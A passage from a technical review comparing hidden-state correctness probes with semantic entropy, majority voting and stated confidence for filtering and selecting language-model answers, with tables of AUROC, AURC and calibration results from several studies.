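| HealthBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
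| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| MATH | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes have their largest lead on long responses. To compute semantic entropy there, Obeso and colleagues cut the response just before a name or date, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. Semantic entropy probably does poorly here because long text often has several correct continuations. A model listing a drug's side effects could continue with any of a dozen true ones, so the entropy is high even though nothing is wrong.

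Results for short answers are mixed. Token entropy ranked the smaller Llama's trivia answers better than the linear probe did, and it needs no training or extra samples.

A probe can rank single entities well and still be a poor filter for whole responses. On LongFact, the LoRA probe for the larger Llama catches 72% of fabricated entities at a threshold where it wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. Suppose a response contains 20 entities, all correct. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A rule that withholds any flagged response would then withhold most of the good long ones. It makes more sense to mark the doubtful entities and show the rest.

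### Errors that entropy cannot catch

Phillips and colleagues made the closest comparison of probes with semantic entropy for selective answering. They took 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (multiple-choice medical exam questions rewritten without the choices). Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered each question once at a low temperature, and a language model graded the answers. To calculate semantic entropy, they had each model generate ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 1.

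The correctness probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For each model and question set, it was trained on 700 graded answers, with 150 questions for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing. A second logistic regression combined the probe's score with the entropy. The last three columns of the table give AUROCs.

| Questions | Model | Precision without filter | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
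|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 52% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral 8B | 72% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| BioASQ | Qwen3 4B | 40% | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| BioASQ | Gemma 3 4B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
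| BioASQ | Ministral 8B | 50% | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| MedicalQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| MedicalQA | Qwen3 4B | 23% | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| MedicalQA | Gemma 3 4B | 17% | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| MedicalQA | Ministral 8B | 23% | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe in eight of the twelve cases, a lower one in three, and the same in one. With only 150 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.06, so many of these gaps could be due to chance.

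The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the probe, which uses only the prompt, while semantic entropy uses ten finished answers. But the probe was trained on 700 graded answers, and semantic entropy required none.

Phillips and colleagues report excess area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Adding back the approximate area for a perfect ranking gives the full AURC, and one minus that is the precision averaged over all coverages. For Qwen on TriviaQA, this average is about 77% with semantic entropy, 80% with the probe and 82% with both, against 52% with no filter. For Llama, it is about 88% with semantic entropy, 84% with the probe and 87% with both, against 64% with no filter. Either filter alone adds at least 20 points, and the two differ by only a few points.

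The probe helps Qwen because many of that model's errors are confidently wrong answers, which semantic entropy does not separate from correct answers that the model repeats every time. The probe gives these answers different scores, and often scores the wrong ones as riskier.

Ties at zero also limit how strict an entropy filter can be. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers have an entropy of zero and 10 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that still shows any answers shows all 50, with an error rate of 20%. Tightening it further can't bring the error rate down to 15%, because the filter would then show nothing. Phillips and colleagues call this limit a risk floor. A second score can lower it by ranking the 50 tied answers.

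Ministral's failure to reach a 15% error rate on BioASQ, mentioned earlier, is an example of this. Adding the probe lowered the minimum error rate it could reach. It also reduced the excess AURC of semantic entropy from 0.132 to 0.114, even though the AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.791. The combined score made more ranking mistakes overall but fewer among the top-ranked answers, which are the ones a strict filter keeps.

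### Does the filter reach the error rate it aims for?

Someone who deploys a filter will usually have a target, such as an error rate of at most 10%. Phillips and colleagues set the threshold on the 150 calibration questions, choosing the one that showed the most answers while keeping the error rate there within the target. They then measured the error rate on the test questions. Target calibration error, TCE, is the average gap between the two:

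$$\text{TCE} = \operatorname{mean}_{\alpha}\,\bigl|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha) - \alpha\bigr|$$

Here α is the target, from 5% to 30%, and R_test(α) is the selective risk on the test questions at the threshold chosen for α. If targets of 10%, 20% and 30% produced actual error rates of 14%, 21% and 27%, the gaps would be 4, 1 and 3 points and the TCE would be 0.027.

TCE does not measure coverage, so a filter could score well while showing very few answers. It also penalizes error rates below the target as much as those above it. If a filter shows no answers, Phillips and colleagues substitute the model's overall error rate for the missing R_test.

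The table gives TCE averaged over the four models. The column for the combined score averages their results for each model.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.084 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| BioASQ | 0.109 | 0.215 | 0.156 |
| MedicalQA | 0.411 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

On TriviaQA, the combined score missed its target by about 5 points on average, compared with 8 for semantic entropy. Most of this gain came from Gemma, whose TCE fell from 0.215 to 0.057. On BioASQ, the combined score did worse on average because of Qwen, whose TCE rose from 0.197 to 0.389. It made almost no difference for the other three models taken together.

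Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding a probe generally improves entropy-based filters. This conclusion holds best for the entropy scores that need less compute. On TriviaQA, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had a mean AUROC of 0.65, and adding the probe raised it to 0.81. But the probe alone reached 0.80, so the log-probability contributed very little.

The evidence is weaker for semantic entropy. Adding the probe raised its AUROC in only five of the twelve cases, all of them for Qwen or Gemma, and lowered it for Llama and Ministral on every question set. One possible cause is that the combined score was trained on the same 700 questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on questions it has seen, so the combination may have given it too much weight. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it mild.

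MedicalQA was the clearest failure. The models answered only 17% to 23% of these questions correctly, so a filter would have to find the few correct answers among many wrong ones just to reach an error rate of 30%. The probe also had few correct answers to learn from, about 120 of the 700 training answers for Gemma. For Ministral, the probe's AUROC was 0.569, close to chance.

Gemma's results on MedicalQA show that a better ranking may still be of no use at the required error rate. Adding the probe raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.701 to 0.789, but it also raised the TCE from 0.519 to 0.657. The formula gives almost exactly that TCE for a filter that withholds every answer, since Gemma's overall error rate of 83% is about 65 points above the average target. Apparently, no group of answers selected by the combined score met even the loosest target.

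### What the extra samples cost

Semantic entropy requires the model to generate ten extra answers to each question and another model to compare their meanings. A probe at the end of the prompt adds almost no computation.

Phillips and colleagues also tested combining the correctness probe with a semantic entropy probe, which estimates semantic entropy from the same hidden state. When in use, the combination needs only a single pass through the model and no sampling. On TriviaQA it nearly matched semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers, with a mean AUROC of 0.82 against 0.83. It was further behind on BioASQ (0.73 against 0.76) and MedicalQA (0.66 against 0.70).

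This saving matters more as models get larger and answers get longer. *Simple factuality probes detect hallucinations in long-form natural language generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) applies probes to long answers from models with up to 405 billion parameters, where repeated sampling takes a lot of computation.

### When several finished answers agree

Some systems already sample several answers to each question, so they can measure agreement without further sampling. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested whether a probe adds anything when this agreement is available. Kirin trained linear probes on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that sends each token through the same 48 layers four times. The probes used hidden states from all four passes. Similar probes also worked on an ordinary model, so the method does not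 depend on looping.

Most of the tests used synthetic logic questions, in which the model has to work out whether a short list of facts and rules proves a statement, disproves it or leaves it open. The model attempted each question four times, writing out its reasoning before its final answer. About a quarter of these attempts gave no readable answer, usually because they ran out of tokens, and Kirin left them out.

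One probe read everything up to the final-answer line. The baseline used four surface features of the same text: its length, the average and lowest log-probability of its tokens, and whether the attempt hit the token limit. Kirin ranked 614 answers to 201 test questions, with and without the hidden states. At 70% coverage, 92.6% of the answers kept were correct with the probe and 88.4% with the surface features alone, or about 32 errors instead of 50 among 430 answers. Coverage here is the share of answers kept, so some questions may have had all their answers withheld.

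This comparison shows that the probe does more than detect long or hesitant answers, but the probe could still be detecting hard questions. Kirin checked this with a baseline that also included the prompt's length and the number of reasoning steps the question requires. The probe still raised AUROC by 0.11 on the 680 questions of the main experiment, but by only 0.03 on 599 new questions (95% interval −0.03 to 0.10).

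The answer was also often already available to the probe. In a large part of the data, 56% of the readable attempts stated the correct conclusion before the final-answer line. A filter can use that information because it is applied after the model has finished, but the result is then a check on a completed answer rather than a forecast.

To test whether a probe can predict correctness before the model answers, Kirin trained an "answer-free" probe on only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding attempts where the model had already stated an answer by then. Its AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for the log-probabilities of the same tokens. Much of this lead may come from question difficulty. On 1,164 new and harder questions, the probe reached 0.683, and log-probabilities combined with simple facts about the question reached 0.681. Adding the probe to that combination gave 0.734,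 but the interval for the gain just included zero.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so it was detecting something about the attempt. That signal was also visible in the text, since DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned to score answers from the same words, ranked the right answer higher in 72% of the pairs.

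Kirin then gave a new baseline everything known once all four attempts have finished: how many of the other answers agree, each answer's length, log-probability and token entropy, and the facts about the question. Adding the answer-free probe changed AURC by −0.0004 on the logic questions and by +0.0004 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the probe read 96 tokens instead of 48. Both intervals included zero. Because the baseline combined all these features, the test does not show how much of the baseline's strength came from agreement alone.

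The counts suggest that much of the separation between right and wrong answers came from agreement. Of 2,376 answers to logic questions, 1,855 agreed with every other readable answer to the same question, and only 36 of these were wrong. The other 521 answers contained 175 of the 211 errors. The probe still ranked the unanimous answers better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.69, but they contained too few errors for this to matter. Qwen's trivia answers contained many more unanimous errors, and there the probe did improve on semantic entropy. Adding a probe to sampling therefore helps most when a model often repeats its mistakes.

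Kirin compared the agreement baseline only with the answer-free probe, not with the probe that produced the 92.6%. On the logic questions, a system could also use the answer-free probe to abandon a doubtful attempt after 48 tokens, without finishing the attempt, which may run to 448 tokens, or waiting for three more attempts. AURC does not measure this advantage.

### Larger models

Phillips and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters and warn that larger models may fail in other ways. On TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe beat semantic entropy by 0.01 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and by 0.14 for the one with 70 billion. This hints that the probe's lead may grow with model size, but two models are too few to establish a trend, particularly as they come from different releases.

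For the largest commercial models, the closest available figures come from a filter that doesn't use a probe. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, a consistency check between two samples kept about 85% of GPT-5's correct answers. On the same benchmark, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B kept 45%. GPT-5 started with nearly twice the precision, so the difference may come from the models rather than the filters. Outside researchers cannot easily settle this by training a probe on GPT-5, because its hidden states are not public.

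## Can a probe pick the right answer from several samples?

A system that samples several answers to each question must choose one before deciding whether to show it. Majority voting picks the most common answer. The system could instead score each answer with a correctness probe and pick the one with the highest score, which might find a right answer that the model rarely gives. But a high AUROC does not guarantee that the probe will give a right answer the highest score.

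### Easy questions and right answers

Telling which questions a model can answer is one ability, and telling which of its answers to a single question is right is another. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates them with an example of two questions, each with ten answers. For the easy question, nine answers are right and all ten score 1. For the hard question, one answer is right and all ten score 0. Pooling the twenty answers gives ten right and ten wrong, so there are 100 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 81 pairs, lower in one and the same in 18:

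$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{81 + 18/2}{100} = 0.90$$

Within each question, every pair of one right and one wrong answer is a tie, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5. Researchers usually compute this AUROC for each question and average the results. They leave out questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, because these contain no such pairs.

The distinction also matters for weighted voting, which gives more weight to samples with higher confidence. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) point out that a score which depends only on the question is useless here, because it gives every vote the same weight. They also found that the ranking of two answers to the same question became more reliable as the gap between their scores grew, so a narrow lead is weak evidence for preferring an answer.

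### A thousand samples per question

Gekhman and colleagues tested the ranking of answers to the same question, using about 1,700 questions for each of their three models. For each question they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions for which every sampled answer was right.

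For one question, let A be the set of right answers, W the set of wrong ones and S(a) the score of answer a. Gekhman and colleagues define

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\bigl[S(a) > S(w)\bigr]$$

K is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. It is almost the same as the AUROC for that question, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success, and each distinct answer counts once, however often the model gives it.

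The study compared four scores. Three are "external", meaning they need only the model's output probabilities. Two of these measure how likely the model is to write the answer, one as the product of its tokens' probabilities and the other with an adjustment for length. The third is P(True). The fourth score is internal and comes from a probe trained on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. By the study's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

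The question about the Volvo B58 bus shows how K works. The table gives Gemma 2's scores for six candidate answers.

| Answer | Right? | Probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
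| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

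Over the whole test set, the probe had the highest average K for all three models on all four types of question, and P(True) was always the best external score. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of P(True) in relative terms (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma, which implies just under 50% for Mistral. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the probe was trained on 2,000 graded pairs and P(True) had no training. A better prompt for P(True) might also narrow the gap. Gekhman and colleagues also tried stated confidence but left it out of the comparison because it performed poorly.

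They then used the scores to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples. The table gives the share of questions for which each method chose a right answer.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Greedy answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Majority voting | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
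| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Perfect selector | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

The probe beat the greedy answer by 2.5 points and majority voting by 1.7. A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever the samples contain one, would have beaten the greedy answer by 23.1 points, about nine times the probe's gain. The probe's lead over the greedy answer was statistically significant for each model, but Gekhman and colleagues report no such test against majority voting. They also leave P(True) out of this comparison, although it was the best external score by K. The results therefore do not show that choosing well requires a probe.

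A large lead in K did not bring a large gain in accuracy. Gemma had the widest gap in K but gained only 1.0 point over its greedy answer, while Llama had the narrowest gap and gained 3.3 points. K gives every pair equal weight, whereas selection depends only on which answer scores highest. Suppose a question has one right answer and 50 wrong ones, and two wrong answers outscore the right one. K is then 48/50, or 0.96, but the selected answer is wrong.

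### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong, so no method could have picked a right answer from them. Drawing more samples would probably not help much. When Mistral answered questions about authors, the last 200 of the 1,000 samples raised the total probability of the distinct answers found by only 0.003.

For 9% of all questions, the model never produced a right answer, yet the probe scored the added reference answer above every wrong one. When Gekhman and colleagues counted only the cases in which the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, the share was still 7.2% of questions.

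Adding the reference answers to the candidates raises the accuracy of choosing by probe score from 23.7% to 32.0%. This 8.3-point increase is more than three times the probe's gain over greedy decoding. The increase was 11.9 points for Mistral, 9.1 for Llama and 3.9 for Gemma. A deployed system can't get this gain by adding reference answers, because if it had them it wouldn't need the model. It could in principle get candidates from another source, such as a list of manufacturers, and use the probe to rank them.

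This result may be partly due to the probe learning to favour the standard form of a name, which the added reference answers also have. Every right answer in its training set matched the wording of the reference answer, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. Grading errors can also affect the result, because a single mislabelled candidate can change whether the probe appears to rank a question's answers perfectly.

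The perfect selector's 44.3% is also an inflated target, because a model can reach some right answers by luck in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that such guesses may explain why the probe often failed to recognise a right answer among the samples. The hidden states may contain nothing that marks a lucky guess as right.

### Reasoning models and majority voting

Xi and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a probe for each model on sampled answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. Each probe read the last token before the final answer. They chose the layer and other settings using only TriviaQA validation questions. They then tested the probes on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA; EntityQuestions, the source of Gekhman and colleagues' questions; NQ-open, which is based on real search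 queries; and SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.6.

In the table, "mixed questions" are those with both right and wrong answers among the ten samples. Answer frequency scores each answer by how many of the ten samples agree with it.

| Model | Test set | Mixed questions | Probe, pooled AUROC | Probe, within-question AUROC | Answer frequency, within-question AUROC |
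|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3 14B | EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3 14B | NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3 14B | SimpleQA-Verified | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |
| Ministral 3 8B | TriviaQA | 302 | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 |
| Ministral 3 8B | EntityQuestions | 175 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| Ministral 3 8B | NQ-open | 362 | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 |
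| Ministral 3 8B | SimpleQA-Verified | 173 | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 |

The probe ranked answers to the same question better than chance, but no better overall than counting how often the model repeated each answer. Averaged over all mixed questions, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen (95% interval 0.631 to 0.669) and 0.637 for Ministral (0.618 to 0.655). Answer frequency scored 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral.

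The pooled AUROC does not show this because almost none of its comparisons are between answers to the same question. Qwen gave about 7,290 right and 2,710 wrong answers to the TriviaQA questions, which makes 19.8 million pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Only the 266 mixed questions have both right and wrong answers to compare. Each has at most 25 pairs, from five right and five wrong answers, so together they contribute at most 6,650 pairs, or 0.03% of the total. Even if the probe had ranked all of these wrongly, its pooled AUROC would still have been about 0.95.

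To test selection, Xi and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest probe score. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Model | Test set | Highest probe score | Majority voting | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | TriviaQA | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | EntityQuestions | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | NQ-open | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
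| Qwen3 14B | SimpleQA-Verified | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B | TriviaQA | 71.7% | 72.8% | 84.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | EntityQuestions | 23.1% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | NQ-open | 40.6% | 40.5% | 63.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | SimpleQA-Verified | 7.2% | 7.8% | 26.2% |

The probe beat majority voting in three of the eight cases, by at most 0.9 points, and at worst trailed it by 3.4 points. Choosing another layer would have made little difference, since accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 layers of Qwen. Doubling the samples from 16 to 32 did not help either. The probe's accuracy stayed at 77.8%, although the extra samples contained enough new right answers to raise the perfect selector's accuracy from 86.0% to 87.9%.

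Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe is useful for estimating whether a model is likely to be right but poor at choosing its answer. They cite similar findings by Servedio and colleagues (2025), whose work a later section covers.

### How far the two studies disagree

The two selection results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. A fair baseline is the accuracy of one random sample, since any selector should improve on it. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the probe closed 34% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect selector's accuracy, and majority voting closed 28%. For Qwen on TriviaQA, where a single sample is right 72.9% of the time, the probe closed 33% and majority voting closed 28%.

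The probe did worse elsewhere. For Qwen on EntityQuestions, it closed 27% of the gap, compared with 22% for majority voting. In the other six cases, the probe closed 4% to 29% and majority voting closed 6% to 36%. The two studies therefore disagree about whether a probe has a small advantage over voting or none. Neither found a probe that selects answers nearly as well as a perfect selector would.

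K is also not directly comparable with Xi and colleagues' within-question AUROC. K uses a thousand samples at a temperature of 1, which include many odd answers that the model gives only once, and each of these counts as much as the model's most common wrong answer. The AUROC uses ten samples at a temperature of 0.6, which are mostly common answers, and a wrong answer that appears six times is counted six times.

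Differences in training may still matter. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on a right and a wrong answer to each question. Xi and colleagues trained their Qwen probe on 9,987 answers from 10,000 questions, about one per question, so it had little chance to learn what separates two answers to the same question.

An earlier experiment suggests that training a probe on pairs of answers to the same question may not be essential. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to select the best of 30 sampled answers to a question. They trained it on greedy answers, one per question, but the probe read the exact answer tokens. They report that a probe can identify the right answer from the hidden states even when the model frequently gives a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as initial evidence that a probe can improve selection, and designed their own experiment to test it with tighter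 controls.

The reading position could also be a cause. Gekhman and colleagues' probe had access to the complete answer, while Xi and colleagues' probe had access only to the reasoning before it. However, Xi and colleagues compared seven positions, including the last token of the answer and the average over all its tokens, and the position they chose was always close to the best. This makes the reading position a less likely cause, though a probe can do well overall at a given position without being good at ranking answers to the same question.

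Reasoning may make it harder for a probe to pick the right answer, though this is only a conjecture. If a model has already weighed several candidates in its chain of thought, the wrong answers it still gives may be the ones its hidden states represent as plausible.

Probes also seem to do better when the test questions resemble the training data. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested on the same four types of question, while Xi and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA. For Qwen, their within-question AUROC was 0.743 on TriviaQA and as low as 0.561 on the other test sets. Kirin's probe was also tested on the kind of question it was trained on, and it ranked the right answer higher in 74% of pairs, similar to Qwen's result on TriviaQA.

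A score may also separate right from wrong answers better on some tasks than on short factual questions. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), models' stated confidence separated right from wrong attempts with an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models, with difficulty held constant. On tasks in which a model acts as an agent, the average was 0.78.

Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Xi and colleagues varied the training pairs, the reading position and the type of model one at a time, so it is unclear which of these, if any, explains the difference.

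### The risk of taking the best of many

Selection also changes how a filter behaves. Suppose a wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing the threshold. If the model gives n wrong answers to a question and each passes or fails independently, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

If a threshold passes 5% of wrong answers, and each passes independently, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 5% for one answer, 40% for ten and 81% for 32. A system that samples ten answers and shows the best one if it passes will show an error on 40% of the questions for which all ten answers are wrong. To bring this back to 5%, the threshold would have to pass only 0.5% of individual wrong answers.

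Drawing several samples gives both right and wrong answers more chances to pass the threshold. Suppose a model always answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and always gets the other 500 wrong, and the threshold passes 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. With one sample per question, the system shows 300 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so coverage is 33% and precision is 92%. With ten independent samples, it shows nearly all 500 right answers and about 200 wrong ones, so coverage rises to 70% but precision falls to 71%. A threshold set on single answers will therefore let through far more errors than expected when it is applied to the highest-scoring of ten samples.

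Real samples are not independent. If all ten wrong answers get the same score, as they do from a probe at the end of the prompt, they pass or fail together, and the chance of an error stays at 5%. A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose wrong answers have a 50% chance of passing on one question in ten and never pass on the others. The average is still 5% per answer, but the chance that at least one of ten passes is

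$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.5^{10}) \approx 0.10$$

At the same average pass rate, correlation reduces the risk from 40% to 10%. It also concentrates the errors in a tenth of the questions, where a wrong answer is almost certain to pass and drawing more samples does not reduce the risk.

Some of Xi and colleagues' results suggest that a probe's errors on different answers to the same question are strongly correlated. They compared probe scores with Qwen's accuracy on each training question, which they estimated from separate samples. The typical error (the root mean square) was 0.229 for the score of one answer and 0.187 for the average score of ten. If the errors were independent, averaging would have reduced the typical error to about 0.07. On these figures, roughly 60% of the squared error is common to all answers to a question.

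Wrong answers that a model repeats are the hardest case. Xi and colleagues also trained a probe for multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen each test question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in every order, the average probe score was still 0.67, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably accept many of these answers. Majority voting also fails on them, because the wrong answer gets the most votes.

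When answers do differ, weighted voting is less vulnerable to one unusually high score. Suppose three samples give answer A with scores of 0.4 each and one gives answer B with a score of 0.9. Taking the highest score selects B, but weighted voting adds the scores for each answer and selects A, by 1.2 to 0.9. Xi and colleagues tested weighted voting on TriviaQA with a version of Qwen that they had trained to state the probe's score as its own confidence. With 16 samples, accuracy was 77.8% for the most confident answer, 78.6% for majority voting and 79.1% for weighted voting. Weighted voting beat the most confident answer by 1.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3), but its 0.5-point lead over majority voting could be due to chance (−0.1 to 1.0).

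## Does a probe filter better than asking the model itself?

Instead of training a probe, a system could ask the model whether its answer is right, which takes no graded training data. A probe is a better filter only if it puts more of the wrong answers below the threshold while keeping as many of the right ones above it.

### How to ask

Xi and colleagues got a stated confidence from Qwen3-14B by telling it to think step by step about how confident it was, then write its answer and a score from 1 to 100. A program found the score and divided it by 100. If the model left the number out, the answer had no score.

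P(True), which takes a second prompt, comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who also introduced the end-of-prompt estimate described earlier. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, uses a recent version. Several tokens can stand for "True" or "False", for example with and without a leading space, so the score adds up their probabilities. With T as the set of tokens for "True" and F as the set for "False",

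$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in T} p(v)}{\sum_{v \in T} p(v) + \sum_{v \in F} p(v)}$$

If the tokens for "True" have a total probability of 0.6 and those for "False" have 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The remaining 0.2 is for other words and does not count.

A second pass can also check one part of an answer. After a model finished a long response, Obeso and colleagues quoted one of its sentences back in the same conversation and asked whether that sentence contained a hallucination, yes or no.

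Kadavath and colleagues showed that a model's judgment of its own answers can be informative. The standard of comparison has since risen. Phalod asks whether a second pass adds anything to the probabilities from the first. Reasoning models can also reason at length about their confidence before stating it.

### The same answers, scored both ways

Xi and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took the ten sampled answers per question from the test in the previous section and scored each one twice, once with the number the model had output and once with their TriviaQA-trained probe.

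The largest difference was in calibration. For Qwen on EntityQuestions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.529 for stated confidence and 0.014 for the probe, a ratio of about 38. The smallest ratio was about 5, for Ministral on NQ-open (0.513 against 0.106). Both models' stated confidence was far too high. On SimpleQA-Verified, Qwen was right less than 7% of the time, but the ECE of 0.661 for its stated confidence implies that this confidence averaged roughly 70%.

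A filter depends on how well a score ranks answers, and the gap in ranking is smaller. The table gives the AUROC of each score and the share of answers for which the model stated a usable number. The AUROC for Qwen's stated number on SimpleQA-Verified is calculated from an average over three test sets.

| Model | Test set | Stated confidence, AUROC | Probe, AUROC | Answers with a stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
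| Qwen3 14B | TriviaQA | 0.825 | 0.948 | 98% |
| Qwen3 14B | EntityQuestions | 0.812 | 0.913 | 90% |
| Qwen3 14B | NQ-open | 0.705 | 0.826 | 72% |
| Qwen3 14B | SimpleQA-Verified | 0.63 | 0.705 | 85% |
| Ministral 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.919 | 96% |
| Ministral 3 8B | EntityQuestions | 0.734 | 0.902 | 95% |
| Ministral 3 8B | NQ-open | 0.643 | 0.816 | 80% |
| Ministral 3 8B | SimpleQA-Verified | 0.531 | 0.628 | 89% |

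The probe ranked answers better in all eight cases. On EntityQuestions, Qwen's stated confidence misordered 18.8% of pairs containing one right and one wrong answer, while the probe misordered 8.7%. The probe therefore made about half as many ranking mistakes, a much smaller advantage than the ratio of 38 suggests.

Halving the number of ranking mistakes can still make a filter much more precise. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set to keep 70% of the right answers. Of 1,000 answers by Qwen to EntityQuestions, 267 are right, so both filters would show 187 right answers. At the AUROCs in the table, the filter that uses stated confidence would also show about 171 wrong answers, for a precision of 52%. The probe would show about 59 wrong answers, for a precision of 76%. These figures are only rough estimates, because real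 scores do not follow bell curves exactly.

On NQ-open, Qwen also gave no usable number for 28% of its answers, while the probe scored every one. A system that relies on stated numbers and withholds unscored answers can therefore show at most 72% of Qwen's answers there, however low its threshold. The missing numbers also make the comparison less exact, because each method's AUROC covers only the answers that method scored.

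The calibration gap is easy to close on familiar questions. Isotonic regression replaces each stated value with a probability fitted to graded answers, so a stated 95% might become 81%, but it never reverses the order of two values. When fitted on TriviaQA, it cut the ECE of Qwen's stated confidence on that dataset from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly below the probe's 0.015, while the AUROC stayed at 0.825. On the other three datasets, the same correction left an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. A developer who has graded answers to the kind of question the model will face can therefore fix the calibration of stated confidence, but this does not make it a better filter.

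Xi and colleagues trained a multiple-choice probe for Qwen on MMLU, and it also ranked answers better than Qwen's stated confidence did. On new MMLU questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.857, against 0.729 for stated confidence. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it was 0.828, against 0.697. Stated confidence changed less than the probe's score when the options were reordered, but only because it was near 90% for almost every answer.

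Stated confidence does not catch the repeated mistakes that the probe misses. When Qwen chose the same wrong option whatever order the options were in, all the scores that Xi and colleagues tested averaged at least 0.65.

### Short answers and long ones

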